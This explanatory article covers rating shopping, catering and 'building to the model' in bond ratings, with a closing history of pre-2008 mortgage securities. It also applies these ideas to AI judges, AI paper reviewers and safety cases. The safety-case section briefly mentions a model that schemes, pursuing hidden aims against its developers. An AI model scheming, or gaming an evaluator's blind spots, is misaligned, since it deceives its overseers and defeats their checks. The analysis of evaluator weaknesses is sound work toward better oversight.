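# Rating Shopping and the Use of a Few AI Systems as Evaluators

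## What rating shopping is and what AI evaluators do

Rating shopping is getting several evaluations of the same thing and using only the most favourable. The term comes from the bond market, where the issuer (the company or bank that creates a bond and sells it to investors) usually chooses and pays the credit rating agency that grades the bond. This arrangement is called issuer-pays. An issuer who dislikes one agency's grade can try another agency. The same thing can happen outside the bond market, wherever people rely on a certificate and the party that wants it chooses the certifier.

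A gatekeeper is a private body whose certificate others rely on before they buy, permit or publish something. Bonds have few gatekeepers, and three of them, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, have more than 95% of the market for bond ratings, according to *Credit Ratings* (2021), an encyclopedia article. AI systems have begun to do similar work, evaluating other AI models, research papers and written arguments that a system is safe.

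### Ratings, notches and tranches

A credit rating is an opinion about whether a borrower will pay what it owes, in full and on time. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) sets out a typical scale, from AAA at the top to D, for default. The agency can add a plus or a minus to ratings from AA down to CCC, and one step on the resulting scale, such as from AA to AA-, is called a notch. Investors and regulators treat BBB- and above as "investment grade" and everything lower as "speculative grade".

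The letters rank borrowers by risk and do not correspond to fixed probabilities of default, but past default rates give an idea of how much risk has differed between notches. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) reports that from 1981 to 2024, the average five-year default rate was 0.34% for companies rated AAA, 1.09% for BBB, 2.40% for BBB- and 2.90% for BB+. The steps were uneven, since the rate more than doubled in the single notch from BBB to BBB-, while companies rated AA- defaulted slightly less often than those rated AA, one notch higher.

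Buyers rely on someone else's rating mostly because the issuer knows far more about the debt than they do, and finding out is expensive. If every investor in a bond repeated the same analysis, most of that work would be wasted. Regulation adds a second reason. *Rating Agencies* (2024), published by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance commissioners, explains that US insurance regulators convert the ratings of recognised agencies into their own risk categories, which they use in setting an insurer's reserves. A rating can therefore affect an insurer's reserves even if nobody at the firm believes it.

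A letter rating is hard to check. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the rating agencies, warns in its *Updated Investor Bulletin* that there is no agreed method for measuring the accuracy of ratings. Any default may come years after the sale.

Agencies also rate slices of pooled debt, called tranches. Suppose a bank pools $100 million of mortgages and sells securities that pay out of the homeowners' instalments. It can divide the pool into tranches that take losses in a set order. The bottom tranche might take the first $5 million of losses, the middle one the next $15 million, and the senior one the rest. If the mortgages lose $12 million, investors in the bottom tranche lose all $5 million, those in the middle tranche lose $7 million, and those in the senior tranche lose nothing. A large senior tranche can therefore receive an AAA rating even though few of the mortgages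 would receive one alone.

The same rating has not meant the same default risk for both kinds of debt. S&P Global puts the five-year default rate of AAA securities built from pools at 3.49%, about ten times the figure for AAA companies. A bank selling tranches is also free to design them, a freedom that an ordinary corporate borrower mostly lacks. The bank picks the mortgages and decides where to divide the pool.

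### What an AI evaluator does

An AI evaluator is an AI system that others rely on to judge a model, a paper or a safety case. These three tasks differ a good deal.

For models, the evaluator is usually an AI judge, which scores or compares the outputs of other models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the judge receives a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Thousands of these verdicts can rank one model above another. Developers also use them in training, so that a model learns to produce responses the judge will pick. Because any one judge makes mistakes, developers often use several and keep only the cases where enough of them agree.

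For research papers, an AI evaluator reads a manuscript and returns roughly what a human referee would: a summary, a list of strengths and faults, a score, and perhaps a recommendation to accept or reject. Editors and conference organisers rely on it directly. Readers rely on it indirectly when they take publication as a sign that somebody competent has checked the work. Authors can use the same kind of system before they submit.

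A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the idea to older safety-critical industries, where engineers often draw the argument as a diagram of claims and evidence, and update it from early development until they retire the system. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that in air traffic control, a safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. One example for AI is Google DeepMind's argument that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), human reviewers from outside the company examined that argument, which they could do only because the company had published it.

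An AI evaluator of safety cases would do some or all of that reading, checking whether each claim follows from the claims beneath it and whether the evidence is strong enough to support them. *LLMs as Judges* turned the rules for well-formed safety arguments into prompts and had four language models write reviews. The models found some real defects, but they also invented things and often wrote comments too general to be much use to the people who had to fix the argument.

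The three objects also differ in how soon anyone can catch a mistake. People can label a sample of paired responses and see within days how often a judge gets them wrong. The flaws in a bad paper may take years to find. A safety case typically concerns an event that is meant to be very rare, so a wrong approval can go undetected for a long time.

### Shopping, catering and building to the model

A certificate can mislead in at least three ways, and people often run them together under the name of the first.

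In **rating shopping**, an issuer chooses the most favorable of several ratings and publishes only that one. Suppose three agencies would grade a bond AA-, A+ and A. The issuer publishes the AA-, and buyers never hear about the other two. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) pointed out in *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?* that the highest of several unbiased ratings is itself biased, so selection alone can distort the published rating even when every agency is honest.

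**Rating catering** occurs when an evaluator loosens its own standard to win or keep business. The agency that had settled on A learns that the issuer is about to go elsewhere, revisits one or two judgement calls, and issues an AA-. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, distinguished catering from shopping by asking whether the agencies stick to their standards. They also stressed that the distinction is not clean, since an agency feels this pressure only because issuers can shop.

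**Building to the model** means designing something to score well under the evaluator's known method without making it correspondingly better. Suppose a rating agency's formula uses only the average credit score of the borrowers in a mortgage pool. A bank could fill one pool with borrowers who all score 700, and another with half 600s and half 800s. Both pools average 700, so the formula rates them the same. But if 2% of the 700s default, 12% of the 600s and 0.5% of the 800s, the second pool's expected default rate is 6.25%, about three times that of the first. A bank that can buy the mixed pool more cheaply will buy it. This involves no rating shopping, and the agency has applied its standard correctly.

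If an issuer only shops for ratings, a full list of the ratings it sought would in theory tell a buyer enough. Skreta and Veldkamp doubted that this would work in practice, because a tiny change to a security makes an earlier bad rating inapplicable and so hides it. Even a perfect list does little against catering or building to the model, because the only rating a security ever received can still be too high.

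### How much shopping gains

A short calculation gives the size of the shopping effect. Suppose each evaluator is unbiased and its errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of one notch, so about two ratings in three land within a notch of the truth. Real ratings come in whole notches, but letting them vary continuously makes the calculation easier.

The higher of two independent ratings equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is right in expectation. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √2 notches, and the expected gap is 2/√π, or about 1.13 notches, half of which is about 0.56. So an issuer who consults two honest agencies and publishes the better rating gets a rating that is, on average, about 0.56 notch too high.

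The figure is 0.85 for three agencies, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces these numbers from the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, who were considering a manager choosing the most promising of several projects. Real differences between the projects reduce the disappointment, because the best project is more likely to rank first on its merits. Rating shopping has no such reduction, because all the ratings are of the same bond and the highest differs from the others only through error.

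A difference of about half a notch matters more near a threshold. If a bond's true quality is one full notch below investment grade, a single unbiased agency mistakenly rates it investment grade about 16% of the time. If the issuer can try three independent agencies and needs only one to pass the bond, the chance rises to 40%.

All of these gains are proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so they halve if it is half a notch instead of one. Skreta and Veldkamp based their explanation of inflated ratings on this relationship. Agencies nearly agree about a simple bond, and the issuer does better to publish every rating because more information reassures buyers and raises the price. Ratings differ more for complex securities, and past some level of complexity the issuer does better to publish only the most favorable ones. A buyer who knows how many agencies the issuer consulted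 can subtract the expected bias, so the harm falls on buyers who assume the published rating is the only one the issuer received.

### When evaluators make the same mistakes

So far the errors have been independent. Different evaluators may instead tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same cases, which is what correlated error means. Let r be the correlation between any two evaluators' errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). One can then write each error as a shared part plus a private part:

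error = √r × (shared) + √(1 − r) × (private)

Both parts and the total have a standard deviation of one notch. Choosing the highest rating doesn't change the shared part, which is the same in every rating. The shopper gains only from the private parts, so the gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r).

Averaging runs into the same obstacle from the other side. A careful buyer who sees all n ratings and takes their mean cancels some of the private error and none of the shared error. The error of the mean has a standard deviation of √(r + (1 − r)/n). With three evaluators the figures are these:

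| Correlation r | Gain from publishing the best of three (notches) | Error of the average of three (standard deviation, notches) | Equivalent number of independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At r = 0.75 the shopper's gain has halved, to 0.42 notch. But averaging three opinions cuts the buyer's error only from 1 notch to 0.91, whereas three independent opinions would cut it to 0.58. When evaluators make similar errors, shopping among them gains less, but a second opinion also helps less. At this correlation, the error never falls below √0.75, or about 0.87 notch, however many evaluators the buyer consults.

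The last column uses the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r), which Hossain and colleagues apply to panels of AI judges. It is the reciprocal of the variance of the average. The correction can be large for AI systems. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

Correlated errors also make ratings look more accurate than they are. When the errors in two ratings are correlated at r = 0.75, the typical gap between the ratings is half what it would be if the errors were independent, but each rating is no more accurate. A buyer who takes close agreement as a sign of precision will be overconfident.

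### Why the arithmetic does not cover building to the model

The calculation assumes that the bond is given and that each evaluator's error on it is random, with an average of zero. Building to the model breaks both assumptions. In the mortgage example, the evaluator makes a systematic error that depends on the make-up of the pool and is the same every time. The bank knows the evaluator's method, so it searches for the pool on which that error is largest.

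Shopping gains nothing when there is only one evaluator, because there is nothing to choose between, but the bank with the mixed pool gains as much from one agency as from three. Running the formula again returns the same answer, so averaging over three agencies that all use mean credit scores removes none of the error.

A good track record also offers less protection than one might hope. An evaluator can be accurate to within a fraction of a notch on ordinary cases and far off on unusual ones, and a designer will bring it the unusual ones. Similarly, researchers estimate r from cases that weren't built to fool the evaluators, so the estimate may not apply to cases that were.

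Correlation reduces the gain from shopping, but it may increase the gain from building to the model. A design that exploits one evaluator's blind spot gets past all of them if they share it, but otherwise it will often fail with the next evaluator, and the issuer has to fall back on shopping. At r = 1, where the table gives a shopping gain of zero, building to the model gains the issuer the most.

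## How three agencies came to certify bonds

Bond ratings began in 1909, when John Moody, a New York publisher of financial statistics, brought out a manual that graded the bonds of American railroads by letter. Investors, not the railroads, paid for the manual. Poor's entered the business in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1924. Poor's and Standard Statistics merged in 1941 to form Standard & Poor's, now S&P. Nobody had to consult a rating, so a publisher with a bad record risked losing its readers.

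### From manuals to bank rules

In the 1930s regulators began writing ratings into their rules. The Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises US national banks, ruled in 1931 that banks could carry bonds rated BBB or better at cost, but had to write down lower-rated bonds when their market prices fell. In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from buying "speculative" securities, and told them to identify these from "recognized rating manuals". In practice this meant banks could not buy bonds rated below BBB. State insurance regulators later tied insurers' capital requirements to ratings.

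The economist Lawrence White (2009) told the US Senate that such rules gave the agencies' judgements "the force of law". The rules also made the grade matter more to issuers, because a railroad whose bonds fell from BBB to BB lost the banks as buyers, even if the banks disagreed with the downgrade.

### Why issuers began to pay

Investors paid for ratings for about sixty years. Around 1970, Moody's and Fitch began charging issuers, and S&P did the same within a few years.

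One common explanation for why the agencies began charging issuers is the photocopier. An investor who bought a rating manual could now copy it for others, so the agencies could no longer collect from everyone who used their work. Another explanation is the collapse of the Penn Central railroad, which defaulted on its short-term debt in June 1970. Nervous investors wanted reassurance about other borrowers, and those borrowers were willing to pay for it. Issuers also needed ratings to sell bonds to banks and insurers, so the agencies could charge for them.

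None of these explains the date by itself. Office photocopiers had been on sale since 1959, and the bank rules were more than thirty years old. Penn Central fits the timing best, but one scare hardly explains why the arrangement lasted. The SEC's rating rules came in 1975, too late to have caused the change.

Issuers, who gained most from a high grade, now chose the agency. The older arrangement, in which investors subscribed to rating manuals, could also be biased, since a bank that wants to hold a high-yielding bond may also prefer a generous rating. But a subscriber had much less influence over any one grade than an issuer who could hire another agency.

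### The SEC's list of recognised agencies

In 1975 the SEC revised its net capital rule, which sets how much capital a securities broker must hold. When calculating its capital, a broker has to deduct a percentage of its bonds' market value, in case their prices fall. The SEC allowed a smaller deduction for highly rated bonds. Suppose the deduction is 7% for investment-grade bonds and 15% for others. A broker with $10 million of bonds would deduct $700,000 if they were investment grade and $1.5 million if they weren't.

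A rule like this has to specify whose ratings count, or a new firm could sell an AAA rating to any broker. The SEC created a category called the nationally recognized statistical rating organization, or NRSRO. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), SEC staff decided that S&P, Moody's and Fitch qualified because brokers and investors used their ratings nationally. The SEC never defined the term or explained how another agency could qualify, an approach the Congressional Research Service likens to "we know it when we see it".

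An agency that wanted recognition had to ask the SEC's staff for a letter, and the staff looked mainly at whether investors already relied on the agency's ratings. This test was hard for newcomers to meet because investors had little use for ratings that didn't count under the rules. Other regulators adopted the category of recognized agencies for their own purposes, so the disadvantage of being left out grew each year.

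The SEC recognised four more agencies between 1975 and 2000, but they merged with one another or with Fitch. White counted only three agencies at the end of 2000, the same three as in 1975.

In the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, Congress replaced the staff letters with registration under set criteria. The SEC had 90 days to register an applicant or start proceedings to refuse it. The SEC's *Current NRSROs* page shows that two smaller agencies, the insurance specialist A.M. Best and the Canadian firm DBRS, were registered in September 2007. By March 2024 there were ten NRSROs.

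The SEC still uses some judgement when it registers agencies. In March 2026 it questioned whether Egan-Jones, a small US agency, had the financial and managerial resources to rate government debt and asset-backed securities, as Bloomberg Government's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reported.

But the SEC can't regulate the substance of ratings, so it can't tell an agency that its method is too lenient. This leaves a gap in oversight when other regulators rely on the SEC's list. For its insurance capital rules, the NAIC accepted any agency the SEC had registered. The NAIC itself has warned of "blind reliance" on ratings that nobody has checked, according to an SEC staff report (2025).

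### Reputation or regulatory licence

The older explanation for why investors and issuers keep using the same agencies is reputational capital. An agency earns trust by being accurate over many years, and issuers pay for its rating because investors believe it. The law professor John Coffee set out this view of gatekeepers and its limits in a 2006 book, and later weighed it against its main rival in *Ratings Reform* (2014).

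The reputational argument depends on one client mattering much less than all the others. Let g be the extra fee an agency earns from a lenient rating, p the chance that the leniency comes to light, and L the future income it would then lose. Leniency is a bad bargain as long as

p × L > g

Suppose the extra fee is $1 million and the chance of exposure is 10%. If an agency has $1 billion of annual revenue and would lose 5% of it after a scandal, its expected loss is $5 million, so it should refuse the fee.

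Another law professor, Frank Partnoy, offered the rival explanation in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), named after two American television film critics. He asked how an AAA rating differs from a film critic's thumbs-up or a restaurant's Michelin stars, and how far the law had created the difference. A bank may not buy a bond that the agencies have graded as speculative, whereas a cinema may show a film that every critic hates.

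On this view, a recognised agency sells a "regulatory licence", meaning the legal privileges a bond gains when it receives a high enough grade. Partnoy argued that the information in the rating was often worth very little, because bond prices tended to move before the ratings did.

The licence reduces L, the future business an agency would lose after a scandal. If issuers must have a rating from one of three firms, that loss might be only $2 million. The expected cost of leniency is then $200,000, well below the $1 million fee.

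Varma's *Partnoy on Rating Agencies* describes a later paper in which Partnoy compared Moody's with financial publishers, reasoning that firms in the same business should have similar financial ratios. Moody's was far more profitable than the publishers. This fits Partnoy's account but doesn't prove it, because a trusted name that takes decades to build can also keep competitors out and profits high.

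### What happened after Enron

The two accounts differ more clearly on what should follow a visible failure. If the agencies' income depends on their reputation, investors should rely less on their ratings, issuers should pay less for them, and any competitor with a better record should gain business. The agencies would have to become more accurate to win it back. If their income depends on the licence, issuers should keep paying their fees, since they need the ratings as much as before. The agencies would have more to fear from Congress and the SEC, which control the licence, than from disappointed investors.

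Enron, an American energy trading company, provided such a failure. S&P, Moody's and Fitch all rated it investment grade until November 28, 2001, and it filed for bankruptcy on December 2. Its share price had fallen from about $90 in the summer of 2000 to about $4 on the day before the downgrades, so investors already knew that something was wrong.

The agencies' income soon recovered. Moody's profits quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, according to the US think tank Demos, and in five of those years it had the highest profit margin of any company in the S&P 500. No agency lost its NRSRO status over Enron. Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, had downgraded Enron to speculative grade weeks before the three large agencies did. It had sought NRSRO status since the late 1990s but did not get it until the end of 2007.

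This looks much more like the effect of a licence than of a reputation, but Enron is an imperfect test. Enron had published false accounts, and the agencies don't audit the companies they rate, so investors could reasonably put more of the blame on Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen lost its clients and collapsed in 2002, but it was also criminally indicted, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to its damaged reputation. Moody's profits also grew during a boom in mortgage securities, which would have raised its income even if its reputation had suffered somewhat.

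The test is also flawed because reputation is partly relative, and the three large agencies made the same mistake and corrected it on the same day. An issuer unhappy with Moody's over Enron had no reason to think better of S&P. Andersen's clients, by contrast, could move to any of four other large audit firms that had not signed Enron's accounts. When evaluators make correlated errors, each loses less from a failure, even if everybody notices it.

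Several smaller agencies now have the same formal status as the big three. Since 2007, they have taken business in some markets where regulation creates demand for ratings but hardly any in others, which suggests that the licence alone does not explain the big three's dominance. No one has been able to observe a market without the licence. In 2010 Congress tried to reduce regulators' reliance on ratings and repealed the agencies' special protection from liability, but Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, argued that regulators had thwarted Congress's intent.

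### Market shares

The three large agencies had 94.2% of all outstanding NRSRO ratings at the end of 2023, according to the SEC, down from 98.8% in 2007. Their share of revenue in 2023 was 91.9%.

The first figure mostly reflects government debt. More than three-quarters of the 2.1 million outstanding ratings are of government securities, largely because so many American towns, states and public bodies issue bonds, and the big three have about 99% of those ratings. Excluding government securities, their share falls to 79%. They have 86% of ratings of corporate issuers but only 59% of ratings of insurance companies, where A.M. Best has the largest share.

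Outstanding ratings build up over many years, so an agency's share of them changes slowly even when new business shifts. The SEC therefore also gives shares of new structured securities, which are built from pools of debt. Two smaller agencies are also significant in this market, DBRS, which the research company Morningstar now owns, and KBRA, formerly Kroll. The table shows both sets of shares.

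| Share, % | S&P | Moody's | Fitch | DBRS | KBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outstanding ratings, end of 2023 | 50.0 | 31.7 | 12.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Outstanding ratings of corporate issuers, end of 2023 | 43.5 | 26.1 | 16.8 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| New mortgage-backed securities, excluding commercial mortgages, first half of 2024 | 14.8 | 12.9 | 62.6 | 46.0 | 42.5 |
| New commercial mortgage securities without government backing, first half of 2024 | 23.4 | 52.1 | 62.5 | 22.4 | 48.1 |
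| New securities backed by other assets, such as car loans, first half of 2024 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 49.1 | 12.9 | 20.1 |
| New securities backed by pools of company loans, first half of 2024 | 54.4 | 47.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The last four rows give the percentage of new issues, by value, that each agency rated. They add up to more than 100% because most deals carry more than one rating. They also somewhat overstate each agency's role, since an agency that rated a single tranche gets credit for the whole deal.

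S&P and Moody's dominate outstanding ratings but came last for new mortgage-backed securities. KBRA led that market in 2025, according to the trade newsletter Inside Mortgage Finance's *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS*, and Fitch led it in the second quarter of 2026, according to the same newsletter's *Fitch Retains Top Ranking in MBS and ABS Ratings in 2Q26*. The smaller agencies have almost no share of the market for securities backed by company loans.

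### Why corporate bonds stayed with the big three

Richard Sibthorpe's *Finishing What Congress Started* looks at 5,588 investment-grade bonds that US companies outside finance and utilities had sold to the public. At the end of 2024, Moody's rated 98.6% of them and S&P rated 94.3%, so at least 92.9% had ratings from both. Sibthorpe argues that the SEC's usual count of outstanding ratings understates this concentration because it counts the number of bonds an agency rates, regardless of whether they come from one company or many.

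Sibthorpe blames the rules that investors write for themselves. The guidelines of mutual funds, pension plans and insurers often require a rating from S&P or Moody's, and sometimes accept one from Fitch. CalPERS, the largest US public pension fund, accepts only these three agencies' ratings in several of its investment programmes. Bond indices have the same effect, since funds that track an index buy what is in it. S&P owns one family of indices, iBoxx, that uses only the big three's ratings. An issuer could hire a smaller agency, but would still need the larger ones to reach these buyers.

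Sibthorpe works for DBRS and has a stake in the argument. So does KBRA, which makes the same complaint about index eligibility. KBRA has found more opportunity in private ratings, which only the issuer and selected investors see. The SEC, which has no such stake, agrees on the main facts: guidelines commonly specify particular agencies, and many have historically named the big three.

Neither explanation of the agencies' standing fully accounts for the guidelines. They are private contracts, so they are not a regulatory licence in Partnoy's sense, although they work in much the same way. They could be evidence of reputation, since the funds chose those agencies freely. But a fund manager may keep naming the agencies only because other funds and the indices use them, and an agency can benefit from that habit long after its record has stopped justifying it. The habit is therefore not proof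 that funds trust the agencies.

Structured securities are different partly because each deal is new. Sibthorpe points out that a bank can easily change agencies from one deal to the next, whereas switching is much harder for a company with many bonds outstanding. He regards the result as proof that competition and quality can coexist, but offers no default figures to support the claim about quality. Rating shoppers also need to be able to switch easily. A company that routinely gets ratings from both Moody's and S&P has little to choose between, while a bank selling mortgage securities has five agencies to consider for each deal. Moody's rated 33.6% of new mortgage-backed securities by value in 2022 and 7.3% in 2023. The figures don't show whether sellers left because of its standards, its prices or a change in the kinds of deals on offer.

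## Choosing the agency: mortgage securities before 2008

Before 2008, a bank selling mortgage securities had three main agencies to choose from, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, and usually published ratings from two of them. It could drop an agency late in the process without investors finding out.

### How an arranger obtained ratings

The bank that put a deal together, called the arranger, began by sending an agency a file of data on the mortgages in the pool. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a collection of documents from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' inquiry into the rating agencies, describes the next steps. An analyst ran the file through the agency's model, which compared the loans with past mortgages and estimated the pool's losses. The model then calculated how much credit enhancement a tranche needed for a given rating, meaning how much of the pool had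 to absorb losses before the tranche did. The analyst and the arranger discussed the cash flows and the size and rating of each tranche, and often negotiated over them. A committee of the agency's analysts and managers then voted on the ratings. The process usually took two to six weeks.

Arrangers wanted an AAA rating for the senior tranche from the start, so they bargained mostly over the size of the cushion. Suppose one agency wants a 20% cushion under the AAA tranche of a $1 billion pool, and another wants 18%. The arranger can sell $800 million of securities with the first agency's rating or $820 million with the second's, and investors see AAA either way. If the next tranche down has to pay investors one percentage point more, choosing the second agency saves the arranger $200,000 a year. Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, complained that agencies won business by offering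 "the lowest credit enhancement needed for the highest rating", according to *Rating agencies "sold their souls"*, an article on Risk.net.

S&P and Moody's did not discuss their ratings with each other, but Griffin and colleagues report that a banker could selectively tell one agency about the other's preliminary view. If an agency still refused to give the desired rating, the arranger could pay a small fee to break the contract, and the rating stayed secret. According to a press account quoted by Skreta and Veldkamp, banks paid nothing unless they got the rating they wanted. By either account, an agency had to complete the deal to earn the full fee, which ranged from $50,000 to more than $1 million.

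Eric Kolchinsky managed a Moody's team that rated collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities built from pools of other debt, often tranches of mortgage securities. He told the official US inquiry into the financial crisis that he had been able to refuse only one especially questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

Investors could see which agencies had rated a deal, but not which others the arranger had approached. An agency could also be absent from a deal for reasons unrelated to its standards. In April 2007, an S&P employee wrote that S&P had lost a deal backed by a $4 billion pool because it would not cut its fee from $1.4 million to $1.1 million.

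### Honest disagreement or lower standards

Issuers had been paying for ratings since about 1970, and agencies upgraded structured securities more often than they downgraded them until shortly before the crisis. Anyone who blames the crisis on issuers paying for ratings has to explain why the practice did so little visible harm for thirty years.

Skreta and Veldkamp, whose model assumes honest agencies, argued that the mix of securities on sale had become complex enough to make rating shopping profitable. Banks sold less than $10 billion of CDOs backed by structured debt in 2000 and nearly $200 billion in 2006. Investors who had learned from simpler bonds that ratings were unbiased would keep believing it until they had seen enough losses. Shopping can also increase complexity, because issuers who profit when agencies disagree have a reason to make their next securities even harder to value.

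In this model, adding agencies worsens the bias if issuers respond by consulting more of them. Competition may also lower the price of a rating, which makes it cheaper to consult several.

Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro (2012) dropped the assumption of honesty. Their agencies can inflate a rating to win business, and they weigh the gain against the expected damage to their reputation. Competition can make inflation worse here too, but for a different reason. An agency with no rivals can refuse to give a lenient rating and still expect many issuers to come back with a safer deal. If it has a rival, it may lose the whole fee and the client's next few deals. In the earlier condition for honesty, p × L > g, competition raises g, the gain from leniency. It may also lower L, the future income at stake, because the agency has to share the market. The stricter agency then faces pressure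 to match the more lenient one. Agencies should inflate ratings less in a bust, when they have more reason to worry about their reputations.

The two theories differ on the value of a second rating. If agencies are honest, a security rated AAA by two of them has passed two tests and should do better than a security that passed only one. If the agencies are matching each other to win business, the second rating adds little or nothing.

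### Tranches with a single rating

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, studied 30,499 tranches of structured debt that 534 CDOs had bought. They recorded how many agencies had rated each tranche at issue and whether any rating had changed by January 2008.

The raw figures go against the shopping theory. Agencies had downgraded 12.8% of the tranches with one rating, 16.2% of those with two and 21.8% of those with three. But the three groups contained different mixes of debt. Among home equity securities, a category that included many subprime mortgages, 44% had three ratings, compared with 11% of other residential mortgage securities.

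The pattern reversed once Benmelech and Dlugosz controlled for the type of security and the year of issue. Tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than tranches with three, and 7.5 points more likely than tranches with two. S&P had issued about 70% of the single ratings. The extra risk of a downgrade was about twice as large for tranches rated only by S&P as for those rated only by Moody's or only by Fitch.

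The result is less firm for AAA tranches. The estimated extra risk from having a single rating was 13.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis and 7.7 points in another. The second estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it made no difference which agency had given the rating.

A case from December 2005 also suggests rating shopping. After S&P updated its method for rating CDOs, it put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list, and 14 of those deals had ratings from S&P alone. Mark Adelson, who ran research on structured debt at the investment bank Nomura, thought the arrangers had probably shopped for the rating.

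However, only about 6% of the tranches in the study had a single rating, while 86% had two or three. Dropping the stricter agencies therefore can't have caused most of the downgrades. Benmelech and Dlugosz noted that an arranger could influence ratings without dropping an agency. If it credibly threatened to use only one of two agencies, both might loosen their standards, and both would still rate the deal.

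### CDOs with two ratings

Griffin and colleagues studied CDOs rather than the securities inside them. Their sample of 2,790 CDOs, issued from 1997 to 2007, had $1.8 trillion of AAA tranches. Moody's and S&P both rated 84.7% of this debt. When both agencies rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, both did 96.3% of the time, measured by value.

Investors wanted an extra yield of about 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points on AAA debt that only one of the two agencies had rated. On an average AAA tranche of $547 million lasting seven years, 0.04 points comes to about $1.5 million, three times the typical rating fee of $500,000. The extra yield suggests that some investors suspected shopping and assumed that the missing agency had refused. They were more suspicious when the missing agency was Moody's, as deals that Moody's had rated without S&P paid no significant extra yield.

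Deals with two ratings performed worse than deals with one. Griffin and colleagues counted "events of default", which occur when a CDO breaches a condition in its prospectus, such as a minimum ratio of income to interest due. Adjusted for the year and the type of collateral, the odds of such an event for deals with one rating were 0.28 times the odds for deals with two. Adjusting for the yield at issue, a measure of the risk investors could already see, raised the ratio to 0.37. The gap came from deals issued in 2006 and 2007. Among earlier deals, those with two ratings did about as well or slightly better.

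The evidence from downgrades is weaker. CDOs rated by S&P but not Moody's were about half as likely to be downgraded as those rated by both. CDOs rated by Moody's but not S&P showed no such difference once the researchers controlled for yields.

This seems to contradict Benmelech and Dlugosz, but the two studies covered different securities. Griffin and colleagues also followed theirs until June 2010, through a much larger wave of downgrades. The second rating may not have caused the worse results. Arrangers may have sought two ratings for their weakest deals, or for deals they meant to sell to less sophisticated investors. Only 11% of the CDOs had a single rating, so the comparison group is small and may be unusual.

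A more direct test used 716 CDOs for which the researchers had detailed assumptions from both Moody's and S&P. The agencies' estimates of the probability of default for the same deal differed by 30% on average. When the researchers ran both sets of assumptions through the same model, the resulting AAA tranches differed in size by 10.5%. Yet the agencies' published AAA ratings nearly always matched.

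Moody's and S&P narrowed the gap between their ratings by departing from their models. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P allowed about 7% more than its own model did. When S&P's model allowed 10% more than Moody's, Moody's went about 3.5% above its own. S&P's larger response fits with what investors were willing to pay, since an arranger lost less money by leaving out S&P than by leaving out Moody's.

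Larger adjustments predicted larger downgrades. If analysts had made the adjustments because they knew of a strength that their own model ignored and the rival's model happened to reflect, such as favorable legal terms, the deals with generous adjustments should have done at least as well as the others. And where S&P had originally seen more risk than Moody's did, S&P later cut its rating further, as though each agency were returning to its first opinion. Griffin and colleagues interpret these patterns as evidence that the agencies were catering to issuers.

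### Large clients and the growth of Fitch

If agencies were loosening their standards to keep business, their largest clients should have benefited most. In two papers that Griffin and colleagues summarise, the economists Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan found that large issuers of mortgage-backed securities received more favorable ratings and that their securities later performed worse. These issuers also had to pay higher yields, so investors had at least partly noticed. Below AAA, tranches with one rating had yields 7% to 9% higher than tranches with three (an 8% increase would raise a yield of 5% to 5.4%).

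Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) studied corporate bonds, for which Fitch became a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P in the late 1990s. The share of investment-grade ratings rose as competition increased, as Coffee (2009) told the Senate. Safer companies could explain that rise, but would less easily explain Becker and Milbourn's other finding, that ratings became less informative. They found no support for rating shopping, which is unsurprising because most large companies already used both Moody's and S&P. Other researchers found some rating shopping among corporate bonds close to the investment-grade boundary.

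### Emails about lost deals

These studies can show that agencies moved towards their rivals, but not what the analysts were thinking. The subcommittee's documents sometimes record it.

In May 2004, an S&P employee reported that Moody's had won a "huge" mortgage deal from the Japanese bank Mizuho because S&P had asked for much more credit enhancement. It was too late to win the deal back, but the employee wanted to fix the problem before the next deals. In August, another S&P employee wrote about a meeting to discuss changing the criteria for some CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". The Mizuho deal was an ordinary case of shopping, in which the stricter agency lost, but changing the criteria to avoid losing the next deal would be catering.

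Some arrangers made the threat openly. In May 2006, a banker at UBS heard that S&P was about to tighten its criteria for mortgage securities and warned that UBS might have to use only Moody's and Fitch for its CDOs. S&P introduced the tougher criteria in July anyway, requiring about 40% more protection for new BBB-rated subprime securities. But it did not apply them to securities it had already rated. Doing so might have forced it to downgrade many of them.

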